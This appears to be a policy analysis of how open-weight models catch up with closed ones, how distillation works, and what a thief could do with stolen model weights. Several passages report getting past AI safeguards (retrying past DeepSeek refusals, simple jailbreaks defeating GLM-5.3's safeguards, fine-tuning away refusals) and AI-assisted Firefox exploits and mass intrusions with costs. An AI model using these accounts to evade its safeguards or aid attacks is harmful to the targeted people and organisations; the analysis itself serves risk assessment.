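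Kimi K3's poor hacking results in July would have been a bad basis for a forecast. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the same model with much more of the later stages of training. (*The Decoder* suggested that Kimi K3 had been weak at hacking because it learned partly from the answers of closed models that refuse to show such skills.)

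### Moonshot's attempt to hold back hacking skill

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing it. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at attacking software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

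Moonshot measured the effect of the removal with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux operating system. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Moonshot also trained a version without the removal for comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test.

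| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. At the rate Moonshot's models had been improving on this test, the removal set hacking ability back by very roughly two to four weeks. The lower estimate measures progress in percentage points, and the higher one measures it in odds, which give more weight to gains near the top of the scale.

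A small effect makes sense if hacking draws mostly on general programming skill. A model that can find and fix a bug in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026), and that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's December test fits that claim, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model from June and failed on a network that newer closed models had solved. Moonshot also argues that free models help defenders, for instance by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

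But the removal did little to keep hacking skill out of free models. The released model can still take over a simulated company network with antivirus software on every machine. Even if Moonshot had removed more, people could still have used DeepSeek's model, which is also free to download and scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Anyone who downloads Kimi can also train it further on security material, which might restore some of what Moonshot removed.

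### Downloading a model and running it at home

Some free models are too large for people to run on their own machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill several terabytes at the usual levels of precision, while the graphics card in a good home computer has a few dozen gigabytes of memory. Most people who use a model of that size pay a hosting company to run it. This is cheap, but the company could keep records or refuse a customer, as the developer of a closed model can.

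Smaller models avoid this problem but take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If the same held for hacking, a model as capable as Mythos 5 would run on a home computer by about June 2027. This extrapolation is loose, because Epoch's finding concerns general ability and predates the jumps of 2026. Small models may also do worse on long attacks than we would expect from their general scores.

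## How much does catching up depend on access to the leading models?

The developers of open-weight models could be keeping up with the leaders for two reasons. Methods, data and chips keep improving, which would make a model cheaper to match even if its developer had never let anyone use it. Followers can also train on text that the leaders' models write, as long as they can get it. Training on this text probably cuts the computation a follower needs several-fold. Without it, followers might reach a given capability six to twenty months later, but the cost of reaching it would keep falling.

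### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer first collects prompts, such as programming problems. It sends them to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time. The student usually goes on to reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems itself and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

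Distillation originally meant learning from more than the teacher's text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one. Call the teacher's probability for a token *q* and the student's *p*. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a developer who can see the teacher's probabilities trains the student to match them. In the simplest version, that means minimising

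−Σ *q*(token) × log *p*(token)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens at each position. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the program picked, so the formula shrinks to −log *p*(picked token).

Suppose the teacher gives "car" a probability of 60% and "automobile" 35%, and the program picks "car". A student trained on the probabilities learns from this example that both words fit. If it were trained only on the text, it would learn from this example that "automobile" was as wrong as "banana", and would need many more examples to learn that "automobile" also fits.

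Students can also learn a lot from the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a small Llama model to solve school arithmetic problems. The model solved 3% of the test problems after training on only questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on worked reasoning from one of three commercial models. It had scored below 1% before this training, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. On harder competition problems, the reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

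Developers of closed models therefore tend to hide the full reasoning. Google used to show Gemini's and then stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

### What a holder of the weights can learn

Someone with a copy of the weights can distil a model more thoroughly than a customer can. They can ask it any number of questions and see all its reasoning and the probability it gives every possible next token. They can also train away its refusals, so that it writes examples on subjects the developer's service blocks.

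Developers have used this kind of access to make small models from their own large ones with less computing. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training small models to match the probabilities of bigger ones. The small models did better than they did with the full four stages of post-training, and training them took a tenth of the chip time. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Nvidia researchers cut a model with 15 billion weights to between a half and a quarter of its size, then used distillation to repair the damage. This took up to 40 times fewer training tokens per model than training from scratch. Neither team compared its method with distillation from text alone, so we can't tell from these figures how much more a thief could learn than a customer.

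Better access to the teacher model helps only up to a point. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) reports experiments on teachers and students with up to 12.6 billion weights. With enough data and computation, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation, and a teacher that was too strong for its student could make the student worse. Distillation saved computation only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. For followers, the teacher already exists because the leader has trained it.

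### Catching up with a tenth of the computation

Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' computation could make up the difference. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs.

Ho doubts that followers can close the gap with their own inventions. A shortage of chips pushes them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has developed several methods that save computation. But the leaders can run more experiments, and two of them, OpenAI and Google, developed reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model.

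Copying can work even without access to the model. About seven months after Google DeepMind released the protein model AlphaFold 2, a small team of academics published a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team had known only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, and DeepMind published the details on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, but Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computation to train. Several companies also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Ho has heard that Anthropic had one in about two weeks.

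Still, Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap, partly because the leaders can copy the followers in return. This is a good objection when predicting who will win a race, but it matters much less when judging the effect of a leak. A follower that only wants to match a stolen model gets the full saving from a copied method, whatever the leader does next.

Ho thinks followers gain most from training on the leading models' outputs. DeepSeek tried this by training several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1.

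| Model | Weights in use for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation reduced pre-training computation several-fold as measured by GPQA, and a hundredfold or more as measured by MATH. Ho is suspicious of such a large difference between the two tests, and would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

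According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained these students on about 800,000 samples of ordinary text prepared with R1. Ho seems to be mistaken in writing that they learned from R1's full probabilities. Because the training data was text, a customer could get similar results from any closed model whose reasoning it could see.

Distillation also beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Mistral made a similar comparison and found a much smaller difference, an average score of 60.7 against 58.9. The benefit of distillation may depend on how good a developer already is at reinforcement learning.

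Ho estimates the saving across a wider range of abilities from Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so Ho treats sixfold as the most it could have saved. He also notes that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models are worse at recalling facts.

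Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the resources needed to catch up several-fold, but probably not tenfold. He expects much larger savings for anyone who wants only a narrow skill. That could include someone who wants help with one kind of attack, although those are the skills closed models are most likely to refuse to teach.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

Companies routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is about those that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more such accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly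 extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

The table converts Anthropic's counts into tokens, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

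For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for this kind of training. Lambert therefore thinks that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to make much difference, but that the amounts attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could have helped noticeably. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the alleged Alibaba campaign was larger still and targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks.

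Anthropic says DeepSeek's operators asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which partly gets around the fact that Claude's real reasoning is hidden. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic identified the companies from account records and technical data that outsiders can't check. It also competes with these companies and supports limits on selling them chips, so it has an interest in the outcome of the dispute.

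On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they gave no direct evidence that it had ordered or coordinated them.

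The advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, but many of the teacher models it lists, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original versions of both. Those models could have helped only with later versions.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said that distillation "is a common practice", including among US companies, and accused the United States of double standards (Associated Press, 2026). Two months earlier, at talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials had also defended distillation. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

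Distillation itself is legal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither US nor Chinese law gives them a clear case.

### How much of the progress came from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. The documents are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but they don't show how much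 of Chinese models' progress it explains.

Lambert has made two statements about distillation that are hard to reconcile. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he wrote that distillation probably explained much of how open-weight models keep up. About a week later, responding to Anthropic's accusations, he wrote that he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in what Chinese companies achieve in post-training. In both, he expected distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into the student model's own attempts, which a teacher model's text can't replace.

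*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that copying also works poorly for long tasks. A model trained to imitate another model's steps may make one small mistake and end up in a situation that none of its training examples covered. This could be one reason open-weight models lag further behind in long hacking tests than in short ones.

The US advisory says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because Fable 5 came out only weeks before it. Both accounts could be mostly right if Moonshot collected the data too late for it to improve the model much.

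Hacking is a rough test of what followers can learn without the leading models, because closed models often refuse to help with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro still caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, and Moonshot says nobody set out to teach it the skill. If so, it didn't need to copy the leading models' attacks, although Moonshot may have got some of the underlying programming skill from Claude.

### If the leaders withheld their models

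Costs would certainly keep falling to some extent without access to the leading models. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the training text, so none of its 31-fold saving came from better examples written by a stronger model.

To estimate what followers would lose, suppose that distillation cuts the computation they need by a factor of *s*, and that the computation needed without it falls by a factor of *r* a year. If the leaders withdrew their models, other improvements would take

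delay in years = ln *s* / ln *r*

to make up the loss. The value of *r* is uncertain, because the measured falls in cost already include whatever followers learned from the leaders. The best guess for the total is 10× a year. If distillation saved as much at the start of the period as at the end, it added nothing to the yearly rate, and all 10× would remain.

The saving from distillation more likely grew over time. Alpaca, released in 2023, was trained on about 10 million tokens of distilled text, and a leading public collection from 2025 held about 10 billion, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. If distillation gave no saving at the start of a two-year period and a fivefold saving at the end, it accounted for about 2.2× a year, the square root of five. The other improvements would then account for about 4.5× a year.

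| Yearly fall without the leaders' models | Delay if distillation saves 3× | Delay if it saves 6× |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 months | 20 months |
| 4.5× | 9 months | 14 months |
| 10× | 6 months | 9 months |

Open-weight models now trail closed ones by roughly two to seven months, so a delay of this size could double that lag or more. The lag would keep growing only if the saving from distillation would also have kept growing.

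The real delay could be shorter, because followers could still train on the outputs of other models. Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models may be easier to learn from. Thinking Machines, a US company, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the post-training of its Inkling model, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Withholding closed models would therefore deprive followers only of what those models can teach better than the best open-weight model.

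Kevin Xu's Interconnected essay *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts only a temporary setback. Xu thinks that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer most because they have trouble getting good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. His evidence was that Anthropic had accused only independent companies. The accusation against Alibaba weakens that argument, though a company may distil a model without depending on it.

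Leaders would also find it hard to withhold a model from followers while selling it to everyone else. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' questions and Claude's answers to companies that train models. Uren writes that US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably stopped distillation of those models, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using them. The government lifted the controls at the end of June.

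Developers can make distillation less useful without withdrawing their models. They can hide the models' reasoning, limit heavy users, or give suspected copiers slightly worse answers without telling them, as the US advisory recommends. Giving worse answers would also harm honest customers wrongly suspected of copying.

### How a leak would lower the cost for others

None of those measures works against someone who has the weights. If a leading developer withheld its best model and a thief took a copy, the thief could train new models on its outputs, which other followers could not get. This would be most useful to a company or state that wanted to build its own models, because a criminal who only wanted to use the stolen model would not need to train another.

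People who never receive the stolen file could benefit too. Suppose a state steals a model and secretly gives a large set of the model's answers to a domestic company. The company trains on them and publishes an open-weight model a few months earlier than it otherwise would have. Everyone waiting for a free model gets one sooner, even though the state has kept the stolen weights secret. Because the published model is new, a secret phrase planted in the original might not reveal where its abilities came from.

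The leak could also help groups that train their own models. If the cost of matching a model falls tenfold a year, a group with $10 million would have to wait two years to match one that costs $1 billion today. If training on the stolen model's answers cut the computation it needed fivefold, the wait would fall by eight months, to about 16. The group would gain that time only if nobody published an equally good model first.

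Using a leaked model as a teacher adds the most harm when it is far better than any teacher followers already have, or when it will teach a skill that closed models refuse to teach. If the developer already sells public access to the model, followers can learn much of the same from its answers, so the leak lowers their costs by less.

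## Which uses of a stolen model keep their value as the frontier moves?

A stolen model keeps its value longest when its holder needs one that is good enough for a job rather than the best available. The holder can also benefit long after the model is outdated if they used it in time to get something lasting, such as a better AI model or a database of stolen records. The model loses value fastest when its holder competes against people with newer models, which is why reselling it is a poor business.

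### RAND's case for guarding weights

RAND argues for guarding weights partly because a thief gets the model without paying to train it and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The thief saves less money as the model gets cheaper to match, but the developer never regains control of the stolen copy.

RAND also thinks weights are easier to protect than the other secrets behind a model. An engineer can memorize the design, and much of the training data comes from public websites or companies that sell it to anyone. The weights fill terabytes, so a developer is more likely to notice someone copying them out. Most people who work with a model also don't need to be able to read the whole file.

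Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection once someone else has the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to thousands of open-weight language models that people have modified to disable their safeguards. They think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it tedious.

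RAND argues for guarding AI models but sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The case for guarding a closed model therefore depends on what a thief would use it for and whether a downloadable model could already serve that purpose.

### The best model, or a good enough one

| Use of the stolen model | How good the model has to be | What ends its usefulness |
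|---|---|---|
| Competing for customers | The best, or close to it | A rival's better model |
| Breaking into well-defended networks | Good enough to beat the defenders' tools | Better defenses |
| Breaking into neglected systems | Good enough | The owner's next update, if it comes |
| Help with a biological weapon | Good enough | Better physical defenses, which take years |
| Sorting and translating intercepted messages | Good enough | Very little |
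| Speeding up AI research | Better than the other models the holder can use | A better model the holder can buy or download |

A stolen model stays just as dangerous after better ones appear if the use needs only a good enough model. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. An old model is enough to make such images, even when newer ones are more capable.

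Hacking appears twice in the table because its difficulty depends on the victim. A model that would fail against a bank may easily break into a hospital that runs ten-year-old software.

### Attacks on Firefox with a model behind the frontier

In its October 2026 attacks on Firefox, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a model months behind the frontier. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so nobody needs to steal it, but the results suggest what a thief could do with a closed model of similar ability.

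Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes security fixes as ordinary improvements when it adds them to its public source code. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could recognise such fixes and attack the version people were still using. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model had a few simple tools and the information public on the day of each release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave it no further help. An attack counted as a success if merely opening a web page let the attacker copy a file from the visitor's computer.

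GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. None of the companies that hosted the model blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a real attacker could describe it the same way.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same amount again on Google's Chrome browser without success, although they warn that better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. Because they attacked no real users, the test can't show how many people an attacker could lure to such a page, or how soon somebody would notice the attack.

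The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October, and they expect similar attacks to be harder in future. GLM-5.3 is as capable as it was, but the software it attacked is now more secure. A stolen model's targets would improve in the same way, even if the people repairing the software didn't know about the theft.

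The speed of those repairs varies widely. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but KIberblick notes that updates for routers and phones often take weeks or months. An ageing model would therefore stay useful against those devices for longer.

### Biological weapons

Nobody can safely run a test like Epoch's for a biological weapon, so the evidence about biology is less direct. But physical defenses clearly improve much more slowly than software. Mozilla can send a fix to Firefox's 200 million users within days. The first Covid-19 vaccines set a record by reaching authorisation about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and factories then had to make billions of doses. If a model could help someone cause an outbreak, a copy several years old might be almost as dangerous as a new one.

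A model supplies only information and advice, and its user still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. That makes it hard to know when a model is good enough to matter. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now say they use general language models, for tasks including reading the literature, writing and coding, almost as much as they use specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This shows that the models help biologists with desk work, but it is weak evidence about how much they could help a would-be attacker in a laboratory.

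Developers may also be able to keep dangerous biology out of the models they publish. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which removing biological material from the training text left models with much less knowledge of dangerous topics. One method needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, although it removed many harmless documents too. A similar attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss failed. Removal seems to last best when developers filter out whole fields of science, and it works less well for narrow topics.

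Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge because they overlap so much with ordinary programming, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Free models could therefore take longer to catch up with closed ones in biology than in hacking, and a thief would gain more time by stealing a closed model that still had its biology knowledge. The thief would gain much less if the closed model's developer had also filtered its training text.

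### Speeding up AI research

An AI laboratory that stole a model could use it to help build its next model. The stolen copy would become outdated, but the laboratory would keep the progress it had made with it.

AI already does a good deal of this work at the leading companies. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its agents, which are models that carry out whole tasks, finish the work that researchers give them without further help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

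| Time the task would take a person | Finished in March | Finished in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people who use the agents every day think highly of them.

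Interviewees think less highly of the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, though they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), says people still set the company's research priorities and choose which results to pursue. A thief would therefore need good researchers as well as the model.

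METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier pace. METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

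If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it raises the pace of research to about 1.7 times the old pace. If a stolen model gave another laboratory the same boost for six months, that laboratory would do work that would have taken about ten months without AI, a gain of about four months.

But the laboratory wouldn't have gone without AI. It would have used the best model it could buy or download. In general,

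extra work = (*a* − *b*) × *m*

where *a* is the pace with the stolen model, *b* is the pace with the best alternative, and *m* is the number of months before the alternative catches up. If the alternative would have raised the pace to 1.4, the theft gives the laboratory less than two extra months of work.

That advantage can grow after the laboratory has stopped using the stolen copy. Suppose two laboratories are equally good, but a theft has put one a month ahead, and each will double its pace once it builds a certain kind of agent. The first laboratory builds the agent a month early and works at double speed for that month, so when the second builds its own, it is behind by two months of work at the old pace. This is what people mean by compounding gains in AI research. The lead would shrink if the first laboratory published its methods or ran short of chips or good ideas.

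Banerjee gives a more extreme example, in which someone steals an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. Six months of research with that model would achieve what otherwise takes 30, and competitors could not buy anything similar. No published measurement comes near a fivefold speed-up, but the example shows why an unreleased model could be worth far more to a state than one already on sale.

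The speed-up would have to come from work the model does, because the weights reveal little about how the developer trained it. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the model's design and not much else. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since the thief might get some of the company's methods by asking the model.

### Why research takes so many chips

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. A laboratory with 100 researchers using that much each would need $240,000 worth a day, or about $60 million over a year of 250 working days. A thief would pay less, because list prices include the developer's profit, but would have to find the chips to run the model.

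OpenAI's agents also ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so 100 researchers would keep about 190 agents busy around the clock. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by the value of the agents' work at list prices. Growth that fast can't continue for long, but a laboratory that wanted to keep up with OpenAI would need far more chips next year than this year.

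Research needs even more chips to test the agents' ideas. An agent that suggests twice as many experiments is much less useful to a laboratory that can't run them.

Few potential thieves have that much computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. A Chinese laboratory could still make good use of a stolen model in research, but a criminal group almost certainly could not.

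### Results that outlast the model

Some results remain useful whatever happens to the model that produced them. A spy agency that spends six months using a stolen model to translate and index its old intercepts will still have the index when the model is obsolete. A company can keep the stolen model's answers and train later models on them.

Stolen information can also stay useful for years, because people can't change their medical history as they would a stolen password, and a government can't make a rival forget a weapon design. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on 31 August 2026 on software that schools and offices use to manage printers. One person, directing a few hundred agents that ran on a cheap open-weight model, compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. Updating the software would close the hole, but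 it wouldn't recover any records the attacker had copied.

Previously unknown software flaws are another lasting result. SecureWorld's *Alert* mentions a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that went unnoticed for 27 years until someone found it with Claude Mythos. A thief who found such a flaw could write it down, delete the stolen model and use the flaw years later.

Flaws that models can find probably won't stay secret as long as they used to, because more people now search for them with AI. In Epoch's test, GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt on the newest versions. If models of similar ability tend to find the same flaws, a thief's private collection of flaws will lose value as defenders run their own searches.

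### The hardware a stolen copy needs

A trillion-weight model fits on a hard drive, but running it at a useful speed requires fast memory for all of its weights. The amount of memory is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Storing each weight in four bits compresses the model heavily and may make it somewhat worse. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves computation, but the holder usually keeps all the weights in fast memory because the next token may need different ones.

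The table uses open-weight models because developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, and SecureWorld gives the size of GLM-5.2. The rental figures assume machines with eight chips and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, at about $24 an hour per machine, which is what Karpathy paid when he retrained GPT-2.

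| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Machines needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | Part of one | Up to $24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 1 | $24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 3 | $73 |

A determined individual could own the hardware for the smallest of these. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, estimates that hardware for a "flash" model costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs almost nine times as much memory. Renting three machines to run it would cost about $1,750 a day, or $640,000 for a year of continuous use. These are minimum figures, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and a thief who compressed the weights less heavily would need two to four times as many machines.

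A criminal with one target could afford to run a stolen model. The Firefox attacks took between 12 and 48 hours, and renting three machines for that long costs between $900 and $3,500. The criminal would also need enough skill to set up the model, and would have to put the stolen weights on somebody else's machines.

Using the model at scale costs much more. Three machines can run several agents at once, but each additional agent slows the others, and running hundreds on hard problems would need many more machines. Misusing a stolen model for a single crime is therefore fairly cheap, while mass surveillance or AI research requires the resources of a state or a large company.

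### What if an equally good model will soon be free?

People who doubt that theft matters much can argue that someone will soon publish a model that does the same work. That happened quickly in hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, describes the two models' hacking abilities as similarly strong. In the post's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the US government's CAISI also rated the model highly for hacking. Someone who stole Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it would have had four to five months before a similar model was free.

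The harm those months add depends on what the thief wants. A gang that robs companies every week could commit four or five months of extra robberies, and the later release of a free model wouldn't undo them. A group planning a single attack would carry it out sooner, which would add to the total harm only if waiting would have prevented the attack, for example because the police caught the group's members or the target improved its defenses.

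Once a free model matches the stolen one, a thief's lead in research stops growing, but the thief keeps the work already done. The theft adds almost nothing if the thief has no use for the stolen model until after the free one appears.

The objection fails if nobody releases an equivalent free model. If publishers kept dangerous biology out of their models, and nobody could easily train it back in, someone who wanted that ability would have to steal a model or build one. A group with $10 million would have to wait about two years before it could afford to match a $1 billion model, and a theft could save it that wait. In hacking, a theft could save it only a few months.

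## Does theft or falling cost do more to spread a given capability?

Falling cost spreads a capability to more people than theft does, mainly because it lets somebody build an equally good model and give it away. Theft spreads it to fewer people, but sooner. While companies keep publishing strong models, a theft usually puts whoever gets the stolen model months ahead. If companies stopped publishing them, the same theft could put a small group years ahead.

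### One calculation for both trends

A rough calculation shows how the trends fit together. It is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that each year the leading developers multiply their spending on a training run by *c*, a dollar buys *h* times as much computation, and better methods and data make each unit of computation go *a* times as far. The newest leading model then has *c* × *h* × *a* times as much effective computation behind it as the leader of a year earlier. A stolen copy has only what it had before. Someone who wants to match the stolen copy benefits from *h* and *a*, and has no need to raise spending by *c*. So in a year,

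the stolen copy falls behind the frontier by *c* × *h* × *a*

the reproduction cost falls by *h* × *a*

With illustrative values of 2.5, 1.3 and 3, the copy falls behind by about 9.8× a year and the reproduction cost falls by 3.9×. The spending value of 2.5 is close to an older estimate of 2.6× a year in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives higher figures, with training costs growing 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49×. Their product is 5.2×, which fits Epoch's separate finding that training computation grows 5× a year. The second column of the table combines these newer figures with the best guess of 10× for methods and data.

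| Yearly factor | Illustrative values | Recent values |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' spending (*c*) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Computation per dollar (*h*) | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| Methods and data (*a*) | 3 | 10 |
| Stolen copy falls behind by | 9.8× | 52× |
| Reproduction cost falls by | 3.9× | 15× |

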